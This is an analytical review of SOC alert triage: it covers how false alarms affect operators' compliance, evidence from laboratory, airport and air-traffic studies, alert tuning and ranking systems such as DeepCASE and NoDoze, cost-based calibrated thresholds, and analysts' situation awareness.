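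The calculation also assumes that attackers do not react. If they learn that a SOC ignores Java alerts, they can break in through outdated Java, and the figure of one in 10,000 no longer holds. Ndichu and colleagues warn that analysts who face a steady stream of poor alerts suppress whole categories or skim by severity, which creates blind spots that skilled attackers can use. Sawyer and Hancock consider the possibility that one side deliberately keeps its attacks rare so that the other side's operators miss them.

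### Acting on alerts and relying on silence

An operator also has to decide what to do when no alert appears. The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer named the two responses compliance and reliance, and *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines them. Compliance is the tendency to take the action an alert calls for, and reliance is the tendency to take no action as long as there is no alert. Reliance usually has the broader meaning of acting on a system's output, so "reliance on silence" is a clearer name here. An analyst complies when she investigates the svc-backup alert, and she relies on silence when she leaves the other servers' logs unread.

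In Meyer's analysis, a rational operator's compliance with alerts would depend only on how often alerts are right, and their reliance on silence only on how often silence is right. False alerts should therefore reduce only compliance.

Dixon and colleagues tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while also watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its permitted range. One group had no aid. The other three had an aid that spoke a warning, and the researchers told them whether it was perfect or which kind of error to expect. Each student completed 80 scored trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge left its range in 40 of them.

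Each imperfect aid was right in 48 of the 80 trials. One caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alerts, so 56% of its alerts were true. The other gave no false alerts but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alerts | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to failures (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Time to respond to a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |

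The students who received false alerts did worse on the gauge than those with no aid, even though their aid never missed a failure. They responded to 93% of true alerts but took 1.69 seconds to do so, compared with 0.41 seconds in the group with the perfect aid, presumably because they checked the gauge first. They also responded to 35% of the false alerts. Misses did not reduce compliance. The students whose aid was prone to misses responded to every alert it gave, in 0.37 seconds on average.

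False alerts also affected how the students behaved when the aid was silent. Silence from this aid always meant that the gauge was fine, so they could have concentrated on the joystick. But they controlled it worse than the group with the perfect aid, even in trials with no alert and no failure, which suggests that they kept glancing at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues offer three explanations. Frequent alerts may themselves be distracting. False alerts are also more noticeable than misses and may make people distrust the aid in general. Or the students may have been checking the gauge in advance to judge the next alert faster.

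Each group had about eight students, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. The difference in joystick control between the two imperfect aids was not statistically significant, so the evidence that false alerts are worse than misses comes mainly from the gauge results. After every trial, a green or red flash told the students whether they had been right. Analysts often get no feedback, and a miss may stay hidden from them for months, so misses could reduce their confidence even less than they reduced the students'.

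### An experiment with intrusion alerts

Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, tested how the false alarm rate affects people triaging security alerts. They recruited 52 participants on one campus in North Carolina, mainly through computing courses and mailing lists, and excluded one who failed an attention check. The alerts came from a set of 30 true and 43 false alerts that Roden and Layman had published with the test software in *Cry Wolf* (2020).

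Every alert concerned "impossible travel", in which the same user logs in from two cities too far apart to travel between in the time between logins. In one example, the logins came from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart. Innocent explanations included a mobile device, a cloud server and a virtual private network, which can make a user appear to be somewhere else. Participants had a playbook with typical travel times and advice, and decided whether to escalate each alert. In one group, 25 of the 50 alerts were false (50%), and in the other, 43 of the 50 were false (86%). Nobody told the participants how reliable the detector was or whether their answers were right.

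| | 50% false | 86% false |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks escalated, median | 83% | 86% |
| Attacks escalated, mean | 78% | 69% |
| Escalations that were attacks, median | 80% | 33% |
| Alerts judged correctly, mean | 75% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task, median | 13.4 min | 18.8 min |

The difference in the share of attacks escalated was not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence against a cry-wolf effect because the second group saw just seven attacks, so missing one lowered a participant's share by 14 percentage points.

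The fall in precision from 80% to 33% was significant, but most of it follows from the mix of alerts. This is Axelsson's base-rate argument applied to human detectors. Layman and Roden instead take the fall as a sign that false alerts made people less accurate. The published means imply that participants escalated about 28% of the false alerts in the first group and about 23% in the second. If the second group had behaved like the first, its precision would still have been only about 31%, because it saw 43 false alerts and only seven attacks.

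The same means give a d′ of roughly 1.4 in the first group and 1.2 in the second, with β rising from about 0.9 to 1.2. If a missed attack were no worse than a needless escalation, the best β would have risen from 1 to about 6. The participants became only slightly more reluctant to escalate, perhaps because they considered misses worse. One admitted to escalating many more alerts than seemed necessary to avoid missing a threat. A participant in the second group who closed every alert unread would have judged 86% of them correctly, more than the group's average of 76%, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of triage.

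The second group also took longer over each alert, averaging 21.4 seconds compared with 15.6. People who had stopped caring would probably have sped up. The second group's larger share of false alerts could also explain the extra time, since false alerts that took 24 seconds each and true ones that took 8 would produce both averages. Layman and Roden did not compare the times for true and false alerts. They suggest that people either checked more carefully or saw too few attacks to learn what one looks like. An earlier experiment they cite, by Dutt and colleagues, supports the second explanation. People who had trained on alerts of which 52% were threats later did better on the same test than people who had trained on alerts of which 12% were threats.

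Participants in the experiment had little chance to learn to disbelieve the alerts. The task lasted under an hour, and without feedback they could recognise a false alert only by working it out from the playbook. The experiment does show that people do not immediately become dismissive when few alerts are real attacks, at least when each alert contains enough information to check it.

### Explosives alerts at the airport

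Professional baggage screeners behaved differently. In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) tested 122 of them on a simulated X-ray task. Software drew red frames around areas that might contain explosives, and the screener made the decision. Some bags contained complete bombs, with a power source, trigger and detonator. Others contained only the explosive material, which is hard to recognise because it often looks like a harmless organic mass. The screeners also had to find guns and knives, which the software did not flag.

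The researchers simulated three versions of the software, and Hügli gives the figures in CASRA's newsletter. Compliance here is the share of all flagged bags that screeners rejected, whether or not the flag was correct.

| Software | Explosives flagged | Harmless bags flagged | Precision | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical current system | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Few false alerts | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
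| Switched on for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

Compliance followed precision closely. It differed little between the two versions with 30% precision, although one flagged four times as many explosives as the other. With the typical system, screeners dismissed about half of the correct alerts for bare explosives. They would have caught more of these explosives by rejecting every flagged bag. Hügli and colleagues call this a strong cry-wolf effect.

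The compliance figures are consistent with probability matching but don't establish it. A perfect screener would reject every correctly flagged bag and clear the others, so at 30% precision her compliance would also be 30%. The share of correct alerts that screeners accepted is more informative. They accepted a larger share of correct alerts than of false ones, so they were not choosing at random, but for the hardest targets they still dismissed about half of the correct alerts. The typical system produced four times as many false alerts as the other two, but screeners cleared most of those bags, so they rejected a similar number of harmless bags with all three systems.

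Screeners' own ability to spot a threat mattered a great deal. They caught 79% to 88% of complete bombs, even with the version that flagged only 21% of explosives, and they were confident in those decisions. They were less confident about bare explosives, where the software could have helped most, and they dismissed many correct alerts about them. Part of the reason may be that screeners looked at the frame, saw nothing that resembled a threat and trusted their own judgment. They could do this without having learned to distrust the alerts, though the higher compliance at 50% precision suggests that reliability mattered too.

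Precision would be lower at a real checkpoint, where explosives are rarer. If the software flags 20% of harmless bags and detects 86% of explosives, its precision reaches 30% only when about 9% of bags contain explosives. CASRA puts the real figure at 1% to 2%, and almost all of those are simulated threats and covert tests. At that rate, the software's precision would be only 4% to 8%.

Hügli and colleagues recommend clear instructions whenever precision is below 50%, and the newsletter specifies that screeners should send every flagged bag for a second search. Most countries already do this automatically. The rule works when software flags about 5% of bags, but 20% would be too many to search. An equivalent rule in a SOC, escalating every alert of a given type, is practical only for types that produce few alerts.

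### Air-traffic controllers

The main evidence against the cry-wolf effect comes from air-traffic controllers at work, who receive an alert when software predicts that two aircraft will come too close. After some collisions that investigators partly attributed to a cry-wolf effect, *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined the recorded flight paths around 495 of these alerts. It found that 45% were false, with the share at individual centres ranging from 28% to 58%.

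Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered. But the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that these controllers responded more slowly. Many controllers had already changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared. A conference version of the analysis, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), covered five facilities and 497 alerts. It also found no link between false alerts and aircraft coming too close to each other.

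The share of false alerts cannot explain why the students in the laboratory experiment by Dixon and colleagues slowed down while the controllers apparently did not. In the experiment, 44% of the alerts from the less precise aid were false, compared with 45% of the controllers' alerts.

A likelier reason is that the controllers had good information of their own. They were already watching the aircraft, so alerts were often about conflicts they were already handling, and they could dismiss a false one without having to decide whether to trust the software. The students, by contrast, had to calculate a range and read an awkward gauge while steering with the other hand. The field study hints at the same pattern, since controllers complied less with alerts about conflicts that were harder to visualise. Screeners also complied less with alerts about bare explosives, which they were less able to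 judge for themselves.

The field study also has limits that an experiment avoids. Centres with many false alerts may differ from the others in traffic or staffing, and five facilities are too few to separate these influences. Controllers rarely ignore true alerts, so a modest increase would be hard to detect. The study also covers only a middle range of alert reliability. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts for aircraft en route were a nuisance. This estimate was based partly on how often controllers responded, so it cannot show whether they were right to ignore the other alerts. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness*, experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts from a West African system as false. With that proportion of false alerts, which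 is normal for a SOC, a controller could wait months for a true one.

SOC analysts probably fall somewhere between the controllers and the screeners. An alert about a familiar account with a documented schedule is easy to check, so a high share of false ones may do little more than waste time. An alert that says only "suspicious behaviour" leaves the analyst about as uncertain as a screener looking at a frame around a harmless-looking lump. There is less direct evidence from SOCs. Ndichu and colleagues support the claim that decisions get worse under sustained false positives by citing the impressions of Alahmadi's interviewees and similar accounts from practitioners. The Illinois staff who caught the cryptocurrency miner from a single alert had written the rule behind it themselves, so they had good reason to take it seriously however many other alerts were false.

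## Which alerts should reach an operator, and in what order?

Analysts' responses depend partly on how often past alerts have been right, so a SOC can influence their decisions by changing which alerts reach them. Suppose the new backup software encodes its scripts on 40 servers, including the file server in the svc-backup example, and sets off 40 alerts every night. The SOC could deal with these alerts in five ways.

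- It could tune the detector to ignore encoded scripts that the backup software launches. The alerts would stop, but an intruder who launched a script through the backup software would not set one off either.
- It could merge the 40 alerts into one entry with a count. This loses little if the analyst can still open the entry and notice that one script differs from the rest.
- It could correlate alerts of different kinds. An encoded script, a burst of failed logins on the same server and a connection to an unfamiliar address would become one incident.
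- It could rank the alerts, so that the server with the unfamiliar connection comes first and the other 39 wait.
- It could close alerts automatically, for example when a script is identical to one that analysts have already judged harmless.

Tuning acts before an alert exists, while the other four act on alerts that a detector has already raised.

### How SOCs tune their rules

In *Alert Alchemy*, Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 people who write or manage rules for network detectors. The interviewees came from nine organisations, but seven of the 17 worked at the same security company.

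All 17 judged a rule by how many alerts it raises, and 16 also mentioned its false positives. Only three named missed attacks as a main concern. One was an incident responder, who has to deal with the consequences of a miss, and another had been in the job for six months. At one company, developers try out a new rule on the traffic of several large customers and take a lack of alerts as a sign that it is well written. Such a rule will not flood the SOC, but a rule that could never detect anything would also raise no alerts.

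The interviewees had good reasons to fear floods of alerts. One vendor released a rule that treated an outdated file-sharing protocol as malicious, although many companies still use it legitimately. When the rule reached one interviewee's SOC, it "broke everything". Another team could process about 300 alerts a day, almost exactly as many as its commercial rules produced, and its first-line analysts escalated about five of them. Adding more rules would have widened that team's coverage on paper, but left it with a backlog of alerts.

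Tuning usually means making a rule more specific, which reduces false positives but lets more variants of an attack through. Teams accept more noise when a threat is new or severe. One interviewee would tolerate a 50% false-positive rate for clearly malicious behaviour. Commercial rule sets can contain tens of thousands of rules, and updates overwrite any changes a SOC makes, so the SOC generally has to accept a noisy rule or switch it off.

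Vermeer and colleagues argue that SOCs should improve their rules first, because filtering the alerts afterwards leaves the cause in place. They also found that the people who write the rules get barely any feedback about missed attacks. This weakens the case for relying on tuning alone, because a change that stops a rule from detecting an attack looks like a success until somebody discovers the break-in.

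### DeepCASE and the events before an alert

Correlating events can reveal an attack whose individual steps all look harmless. A device might follow a link to a newly registered website, download a file from a server with a self-signed security certificate, run a compressed program and then contact another server at regular intervals. The website could belong to a start-up and the regular contact could be a software update, but the four events together suggest an infection.

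SOCs have long written correlation rules by hand for attack sequences they know. *DEEPCASE* (van Ede, Aghakhani and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that learns the sequences from data instead. It examines each security event together with up to ten earlier events from the same device within the previous day. A neural network predicts the event from the earlier ones and weights each one by how much it helped. The system then groups sequences with similar weighted events. An analyst inspects a few sequences from each group and decides whether the group is harmless, and DeepCASE applies that decision to later sequences that match. If the network cannot predict an event, the event still goes to an analyst.

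On five months of events from 20 organisations, DeepCASE automatically handled 86.72% of events and reduced the analysts' workload by 90.53%. It underestimated the risk in less than 0.001% of cases, but this is a share of all cases, not of attacks. At the Illinois supercomputing centre, only about 0.01% of alerts came from successful attacks. If attacks were that rare, errors on 0.001% of all alerts could hide a tenth of the alerts from successful attacks.

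The analyst's decision about a group also matters more than a decision about one alert, because a mistake applies to every later match. Ndichu and colleagues add that DeepCASE has little data to work with when a SOC first installs it, and that an attacker could in theory insert extra events to disguise a sequence.

### NoDoze and the chain behind an alert

NoDoze ranks alerts by how unusual their causes and effects are. For every alert, it builds a graph of which program started which, what files they read or wrote, and which addresses they contacted. It scores each step by how rarely it has occurred in the company before. It then combines the scores along the chain of steps, so a rare step that follows other rare steps counts for more than a rare step surrounded by routine activity.

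*NODOZE* (Hassan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two almost identical-looking alerts about a program making an unusual connection to another machine. In one case, an employee had downloaded malware that then encrypted files. In the other, a support technician had run a diagnostic tool. The technician's chain consisted of commands staff used all the time, so it received a much lower score.

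The researchers tested NoDoze on 191 computers at a corporate laboratory for five days, after recording ten days of normal activity. A commercial detector raised 364 alerts, 50 from attacks the researchers simulated and 314 false. NoDoze removed 84% of the false alerts and kept all 50 true ones, which raised the share of true alerts from 14% to about 50%.

NoDoze missed no attacks because the researchers set the cut-off using these same 364 alerts, so that it would keep every true one. A SOC has to choose its cut-off before it knows which alerts are attacks, so it could miss some. The researchers calculated the reported saving of about 90 working hours by assuming that each false alert takes 20 minutes. NoDoze made the graphs it showed analysts about 100 times smaller, but for two of the ten more elaborate attacks it left out 10% to 16% of the links that showed how data had moved.

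Rarity is an imperfect sign of an attack. On the first night after the backup update, the encoded scripts would be rare on every server, while an intruder who used only everyday commands might look routine.

Methods of this kind can also be slow, taking more than a minute per alert according to *Carbon Filter* (Oliver, Batta and colleagues, 2024). At that speed, processing the Illinois centre's 13,764 alerts a day would require about ten copies of the system running around the clock. NoDoze also needs detailed logs from inside each computer, whereas DeepCASE can work with alerts from network detectors alone.

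### Newer results

Both systems are several years old. The survey by Ndichu and colleagues covers newer work, including a 2023 system by Ban and colleagues that reduced false positives by 53% on one enterprise's logs. The reduction is smaller than NoDoze's, but it comes from a deployment with working analysts. Ban also co-wrote the survey, although colleagues who were not involved in his studies graded their evidence.

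L2DHF, a 2025 system, learns from analysts' feedback and refers doubtful alerts to them. It reduced these referrals by 37%, but the feedback was simulated. The survey also criticises the evaluation for its unusual accuracy measure and undisclosed baselines.

R-CAID, from 2024, traces activity back to its root cause. When tested against an attacker who tried to evade it, its score fell from 0.99 to 0.94, on a scale where 1 means the system ranks every attack above every harmless item and 0.5 is no better than chance. NoDoze scored 0.95 in a test without such an attacker.

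These figures are hard to compare because the systems ran on different data. Nine of the 11 representative correlation studies in the survey use one family of recordings from DARPA, the American defence research agency. Ndichu and colleagues found no public dataset that fully supports testing alert ranking. The largest they list, from Microsoft, has 1.6 million alerts from about 6,100 organisations and includes triage decisions, but not details of how the analysts investigated.

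### Where to set the threshold

Whichever method scores the alerts, the SOC still has to decide which scores are high enough to escalate. Suppose an alert has a probability *p* of being an attack. A missed attack costs C_FN (the cost of a false negative), and a needless escalation costs C_FP (the cost of a false positive). Closing the alert then has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN, and escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Escalating is at least as cheap when

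*p* × C_FN ≥ (1 − *p*) × C_FP

Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

t* = C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two errors are equally costly, the threshold is 0.5. If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, it is 1 ÷ 11, or about 0.09. The earlier example of a $20 check and a $50,000 loss gives 0.0004, or one attack in 2,500 alerts. (C_FN is $49,980 in that case, because checking a real attack also costs $20.)

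The threshold rises when a false positive does more harm. Some of the organisations that Vermeer and colleagues studied had detectors that block suspicious traffic instead of raising an alert. A false positive from such a detector can interrupt a customer's business, and false positives were the greatest worry of the people running these systems.

### Why the score has to be calibrated

The formula works only if *p* is a real probability. A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency, so that about 80% of alerts scored 0.8 are attacks. All 400 of the svc-backup company's alerts scored at least 0.80, but only eight concerned attacks, so its detector is far from calibrated. Those 400 alerts might break down as follows.

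| Raw score | Alerts | Attacks | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80–0.84 | 250 | 2 | 0.8% |
| 0.85–0.89 | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| 0.90–0.94 | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| 0.95–1.00 | 10 | 2 | 20% |

The last column gives the calibrated score, so the 0.87 for svc-backup becomes 0.02. If the company compared raw scores with a threshold of 0.09, it would escalate all 400 alerts. With calibrated scores, it would escalate only the ten in the bottom row and miss six of the eight attacks. Lowering the threshold to 0.0004 would again escalate everything. When attacks are rare, even a cost ratio of ten leads the SOC to close most of the alerts that contain them.

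Developers can calibrate a detector without retraining it. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that converts raw scores into probabilities, and isotonic regression fits a staircase that never goes down. Both need past alerts with known outcomes. In the table, one extra attack in the second row would raise its share from 2% to 3%, so a month of data is not enough. The conversion becomes inaccurate if attacks become more or less common, and its probabilities will be too low if analysts have wrongly closed real attacks.

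### A simulation of calibrated scores

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* combines calibration with the cost-based threshold. It tests three escalation rules with two classifiers trained on UNSW-NB15, a public set of network records, and treats each test record as an alert. It assigns a cost of 10 to a missed attack and 1 to a false positive.

| Classifier and rule | Missed attacks | False positives | Total cost |
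|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, raw score ≥ 0.5 | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression, raw score ≥ 0.7 | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression, calibrated score ≥ 0.09 | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest, raw score ≥ 0.5 | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest, raw score ≥ 0.7 | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest, calibrated score ≥ 0.09 | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

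The calibrated rule had a far lower total cost with both classifiers, although it produced 57% more false positives than the 0.5 rule with logistic regression and about 50% more with the random forest. The paper concludes that showing analysts raw confidence makes them miss more attacks, but no analysts took part. The 0.7 rule instead assumes that people who see a raw score will escalate only when it is high. This assumption guarantees at least as many missed attacks, because raising the threshold on the same scores from 0.5 to 0.7 can never catch more. The higher threshold still slightly reduced the random forest's total cost.

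The winning rule changes both the threshold and the calibration, so it is unclear how much calibration contributed. A safety rule that escalates any alert with a calibrated score between 0.45 and 0.55 had no effect, because those scores already exceed the 0.09 threshold. The test data also contain at least 32,490 attacks, whereas the Illinois tool recorded 1,114 alerts from successful attacks in 19 months. The simulation supports using costs to set a threshold, but it provides no evidence about how analysts react to a score. The paper outlines a future experiment with 25 students and 15 practitioners that could provide some.

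### When the team cannot open everything

The formula for t* treats each alert separately and does not account for how many alerts a team can investigate. Suppose a large provider receives 5,000 alerts a day with perfectly calibrated scores, and its analysts can open 300. In this example, "attacks" include everyday malware and phishing.

| Calibrated score | Alerts a day | Attacks a day |
|---|---|---|
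| 0.60 | 100 | 60 |
| 0.20 | 200 | 40 |
| 0.10 | 900 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 3,800 | 38 |

With a cost ratio of ten, the threshold of 0.09 sends the first three groups to the analysts. Each day, 38 missed attacks at 10 each and 1,010 false positives at 1 each add up to a cost of 1,390. Raising the threshold to 0.15 would send only the first two groups and increase the daily cost to 1,480, so 0.09 looks better on paper.

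But the lower threshold puts 1,200 alerts in a queue for a team that can open only 300. If the analysts take them in order of arrival, they open a quarter of each group and find about 48 attacks, which brings the actual cost to about 2,060. With the higher threshold, they open all 300 alerts and find 100 attacks, and the cost is 1,480, as expected. The lower threshold had the lowest expected cost but is more expensive in practice. Its queue also has lower precision, since only 16% of the alerts are attacks, compared with 33% in the shorter queue. The airport screeners dismissed more correct alerts when precision was low, so the analysts might also do worse on the alerts they do open.

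A higher cost ratio makes the overload worse. At a threshold of 0.0004, all 5,000 alerts would qualify, nearly 17 times what the team can handle. The threshold then doesn't help the analysts choose, and which attacks they see depends on the order of the queue. If the team always opened the highest-ranked alerts first, it could keep the low threshold without missing attacks just because of when they arrived.

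The best order depends on the size of the possible loss as well as its probability. An alert with a 2% chance of a $50,000 loss ($1,000 on average) should come before one with a 10% chance of a $2,000 loss ($200), if both take equally long to check. A SOC therefore needs to know what each machine is worth to the company. Ndichu and colleagues warn that organisations without an inventory of their systems are unlikely to benefit from advanced ranking. They also recommend judging a ranking method by the alerts it puts at the top of the queue, counting only as many as the team can open. Most of the studies they reviewed report ordinary classification accuracy instead.

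### Alarms with several levels

An ordinary alarm is either on or off, so an alert with a 20% chance of being an attack looks the same as one with a 0.8% chance. A graded alarm shows several levels of likelihood, such as "possible", "likely" and "very likely". In the calibration example, the ten alerts in the bottom row could have their own level, so the analyst could open them first without ignoring the rest.

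Graded alarms should help if people adjust their responses to each level's reliability. The students studied by Bliss and colleagues and the airport screeners both responded to a larger share of alerts when more of the alerts were true. Both experiments varied the reliability of the whole alarm, so they are only indirect evidence about an alarm with several levels.

The same findings suggest that if people match their response to the stated likelihood, they will ignore nearly all alerts at the lowest level. Ignoring them is sensible for the outdated-Java alerts but would be a serious mistake for the encoded-script alerts. A level that combines likelihood with possible loss would avoid this mistake, though an analyst could no longer read the level as a probability.

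*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* proposes a different grading that labels the model's uncertainty as high, medium or low. A calibrated score of 0.30 counts as "low uncertainty" because it is well below 0.5. A busy analyst could easily take that to mean the alert is probably safe to close, although 0.30 is more than three times the escalation threshold.

### What a filter hides

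An operator can still find an attack at the bottom of a ranked queue, but no operator sees one that a filter closes automatically. The SOC's figures improve anyway, because the queue is shorter. Filters that learn from past decisions can also repeat analysts' mistakes. Ndichu and colleagues report that production filters typically aim to suppress fewer than 2% of attacks, but a SOC cannot tell whether its own filter meets that target without checking the alerts it closed.

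Reviewing a random sample of closed alerts is the simplest check, but it is weak when attacks are rare. Suppose a filter closes 100,000 alerts a month, including ten attacks, and analysts review 1,000 of them at random. They have about a 10% chance of seeing any of the ten. If they find none, they can be fairly confident only that the filter suppressed fewer than about 300 attacks. They can improve their chances by reviewing more of the alerts that scored just below the threshold, concern valuable machines or match a recently added closing rule. A smaller random sample is still useful for finding errors that nobody thought to look for.

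A SOC can also run simulated attacks and count how many the filter closes, much as airports project fictional weapons into images of real bags. If the filter closes five out of 100, the SOC has an estimate of its miss rate that would take years to get from real attacks, although only for the kinds of attack it simulated. Hired testers set off many of the Illinois centre's benign triggers. A SOC that filters out such tests as noise loses a chance to check whether its filter would have caught a real intruder doing the same thing.

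When the SOC discovers an attack in some other way, analysts can also search the closed alerts for signs of it that the filter suppressed, then correct the rule or label responsible. To do this, the SOC has to store the alerts, perhaps for months. Investigators could find the Illinois intruder's earlier scans only because the alerts were still in the logs.

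## Do operators understand what an alert says about the network?

The analyst who opens the svc-backup alert can fail at any of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness: perception, understanding and anticipation. Suppose an intruder has stolen the account's password, and the file server contacts an unfamiliar address a few minutes after the script runs.

- Perception fails if the analyst never learns of the connection. The alert came from the server's log and the connection is in the firewall's log, which she doesn't open before closing the alert.
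- Understanding fails if she finds the connection but takes it for the new backup software fetching an update.
- Anticipation fails if she recognises the break-in and cuts off the file server, but forgets that svc-backup can log in to 39 other servers. The intruder moves to one of them with the same password.

These failures need different remedies. Showing the connection beside the alert would help the analyst who never saw it, but not the one who mistook it for an update. She needs to know which address the backup software normally contacts. The analyst who left the account active needs a list of the machines it can reach. A SOC may struggle to choose the right remedy because it records both unseen and misread connections as alerts closed as harmless.

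### How researchers measure situation awareness

The most direct way to test what operators understand is to interrupt their task. In Endsley's situation awareness global assessment technique, researchers freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask questions with known answers. In a simulated svc-backup incident, they might ask which server has contacted a new address, whether an outsider controls the account and which machine the intruder could reach next.

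Self-rating takes less effort. Operators fill in a questionnaire, such as the Situational Awareness Rating Technique, about how well they understood the situation. But people can't report what they failed to notice, so an analyst who never saw the relevant connection may feel that she understood the alert perfectly.

Researchers can also infer awareness from performance. They might count how often operators miss an event the software failed to flag, or follow wrong advice. This doesn't interrupt the operators, but an operator can make the right decision by luck or habit, or understand the situation and still run out of time.

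The three methods can therefore give different results for the same person. Suppose the alert is harmless and an analyst closes it within two seconds because alerts about svc-backup always turn out to be harmless. Her decision is correct and she would probably rate her awareness highly, but she could not answer any questions about the network. A more careful analyst might not memorise the unfamiliar address because she knows where to look it up. She would then do badly on the questions asked when the screen goes blank, although she would handle the incident well.

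### Analysts tested on their own SOC's alerts

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) collected decisions, explanations and self-ratings from each of 12 full-time analysts at one SOC in the German-speaking countries. They selected six cases from the SOC's records, which together contained 24 alerts and more than 30,000 logged events. The cases were several weeks old, so the analysts were unlikely to remember them.

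In April 2025, the analysts had 30 minutes to judge whether each case was a real attack or a false positive (including benign triggers) and to write down why. They could use their usual console and the database of the organisation's machines, but could not use AI or talk to each other.

| Case | Truth | Correct decisions (of 12) | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled scan for vulnerabilities | Harmless | 12 | 8 |
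| Developer traffic that a firewall rule allows | Harmless | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked connection to an attacker's control server | Attack | 9 | 5 |
| Windows checking its internet connection | Harmless | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated transmissions on unstable Wi-Fi | Harmless | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious script in quarantine | Attack | 10 | 4 |

The analysts made the right decision in 60 of 72 cases (83%), but Moosmann and colleagues accepted their explanation in only 22 of those 60 (37%). Another 35 explanations were wrong or vague, and three were missing. (The results for individual analysts add up to 23 accepted explanations, a small inconsistency in the paper.)

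The 83% is less impressive because four of the six cases were harmless, so an analyst who dismissed all six unread would have scored 67%. In the 24 decisions about real attacks, analysts recognised the attack in 19, dismissed it in four and gave no answer in one.

It is also unclear whether the Windows case was a false positive. Moosmann and colleagues classify it as one, but a footnote describes it as a true alarm because the machine should never have produced such traffic. If the footnote is right, the three analysts counted as wrong on this case were correct, and the overall share of correct decisions falls to 54 of 72, or 75%.

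The gap between decisions and explanations is widest in the developer case. Eleven analysts recognised the traffic as harmless, and some confirmed that they had gone by what felt normal. Only one gave the reason, "developer test", and one of the three graders found even that answer too vague. The graders rejected "download Ubuntu", which names an operating system that developers often use, although they didn't consider it strictly incorrect. At this SOC, such downloads can hide an attack and call for further checks.

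The 37% therefore depends on strict marking. The graders agreed on 82% of their judgements before discussing the rest, and the one who knew the SOC from the inside had the final say. They had reason to be strict, because some of the answers they rejected only repeated the alert's name or copied the console's output.

Moosmann and colleagues conclude that the analysts relied on intuition, experience or rules of thumb, but acknowledge that some may have known the reason and explained it poorly. Participants had about five minutes per case, which most found too short. In an earlier experiment by Kersten and others, which Moosmann and colleagues discuss, four analysts judged 36 of 40 alerts correctly while thinking aloud, with a median of 10 minutes per alert. The two studies used different alerts, so comparing them can't show how much the extra time helped. Moosmann's participants also worked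 alone, although 92% normally consult a colleague when they are unsure.

Even with these reservations, a correct decision is weak evidence that an analyst understands an alert. An analyst who dismisses developer traffic because it feels normal will probably also dismiss it after an intruder has taken over a developer's computer, while one who knows about the firewall rule can check whether the traffic fits it. A vague note is also of little use to a colleague who has to continue the investigation or explain the decision to a customer.

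Many participants complained about missing information, but nearly everything they asked for, including each machine's role and each address's owner, was in the logs or the database. Much of the misunderstanding therefore began at the level of perception, because analysts did not find these facts in time. The structured triage procedure mentioned earlier directs analysts to this kind of context.

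Analysts' self-assessments did not reliably indicate how well they could explain their decisions. One analyst finished in 18 minutes and expressed high confidence without looking at details such as addresses and domains. Another, with more than ten years in IT, gave some of the weakest reasoning, while a colleague with a low opinion of their own ability wrote several usable explanations. None of the 12 had worked as a SOC analyst for more than three years, so the study can't show how longer experience in the job would affect analysts' explanations.

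Moosmann and colleagues attribute three top performers' success to their method, which included comparing several log fields with the database of machines. The results support this only partly, because one of the three explained four cases correctly, but the other two explained only two each, the same as four of their coworkers.

### Anomaly scores on a naval test network

The alerts in that experiment came from the SOC's standard rules. When an alert comes from a machine-learning detector, the analyst also has to interpret a score. In *An Assessment of the Usability of Machine Learning Based Tools*, Oesch, Bridges and colleagues (2020) observed six analysts from US Navy SOCs using two such detectors on the National Cyber Range, an isolated test network.

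The researchers set up a network of about 1,000 addresses with simulated users and attacked it once for each tool. In each attack, they planted a remote-control program on one machine, scanned neighbouring machines, stole an administrator's credentials, moved to another machine and copied data out. The analysts had 75 minutes with each tool and explained their reasoning aloud as they worked.

Oesch and colleagues compared the conclusions analysts reached with two tools. One was a commercial malware detector, which scored files from 1 (benign) to 10 (malicious). The other was Situ, a government tool that gives network traffic a higher score the more unusual it is. A conclusion counted as false if the analyst mistook harmless activity for an attack. On average, 57% of an analyst's conclusions were false with Situ, compared with 28% with the malware detector. The individual results for Situ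 add up to 20 false conclusions and 15 correct ones.

These figures don't show that Situ is the worse tool. Analysts using the malware detector could avoid all false conclusions by simply reporting the files it flagged, whereas Situ required them to decide which unusual traffic was hostile. They also knew that an attack was under way, so they may have judged more traffic hostile than they would have on an ordinary night.

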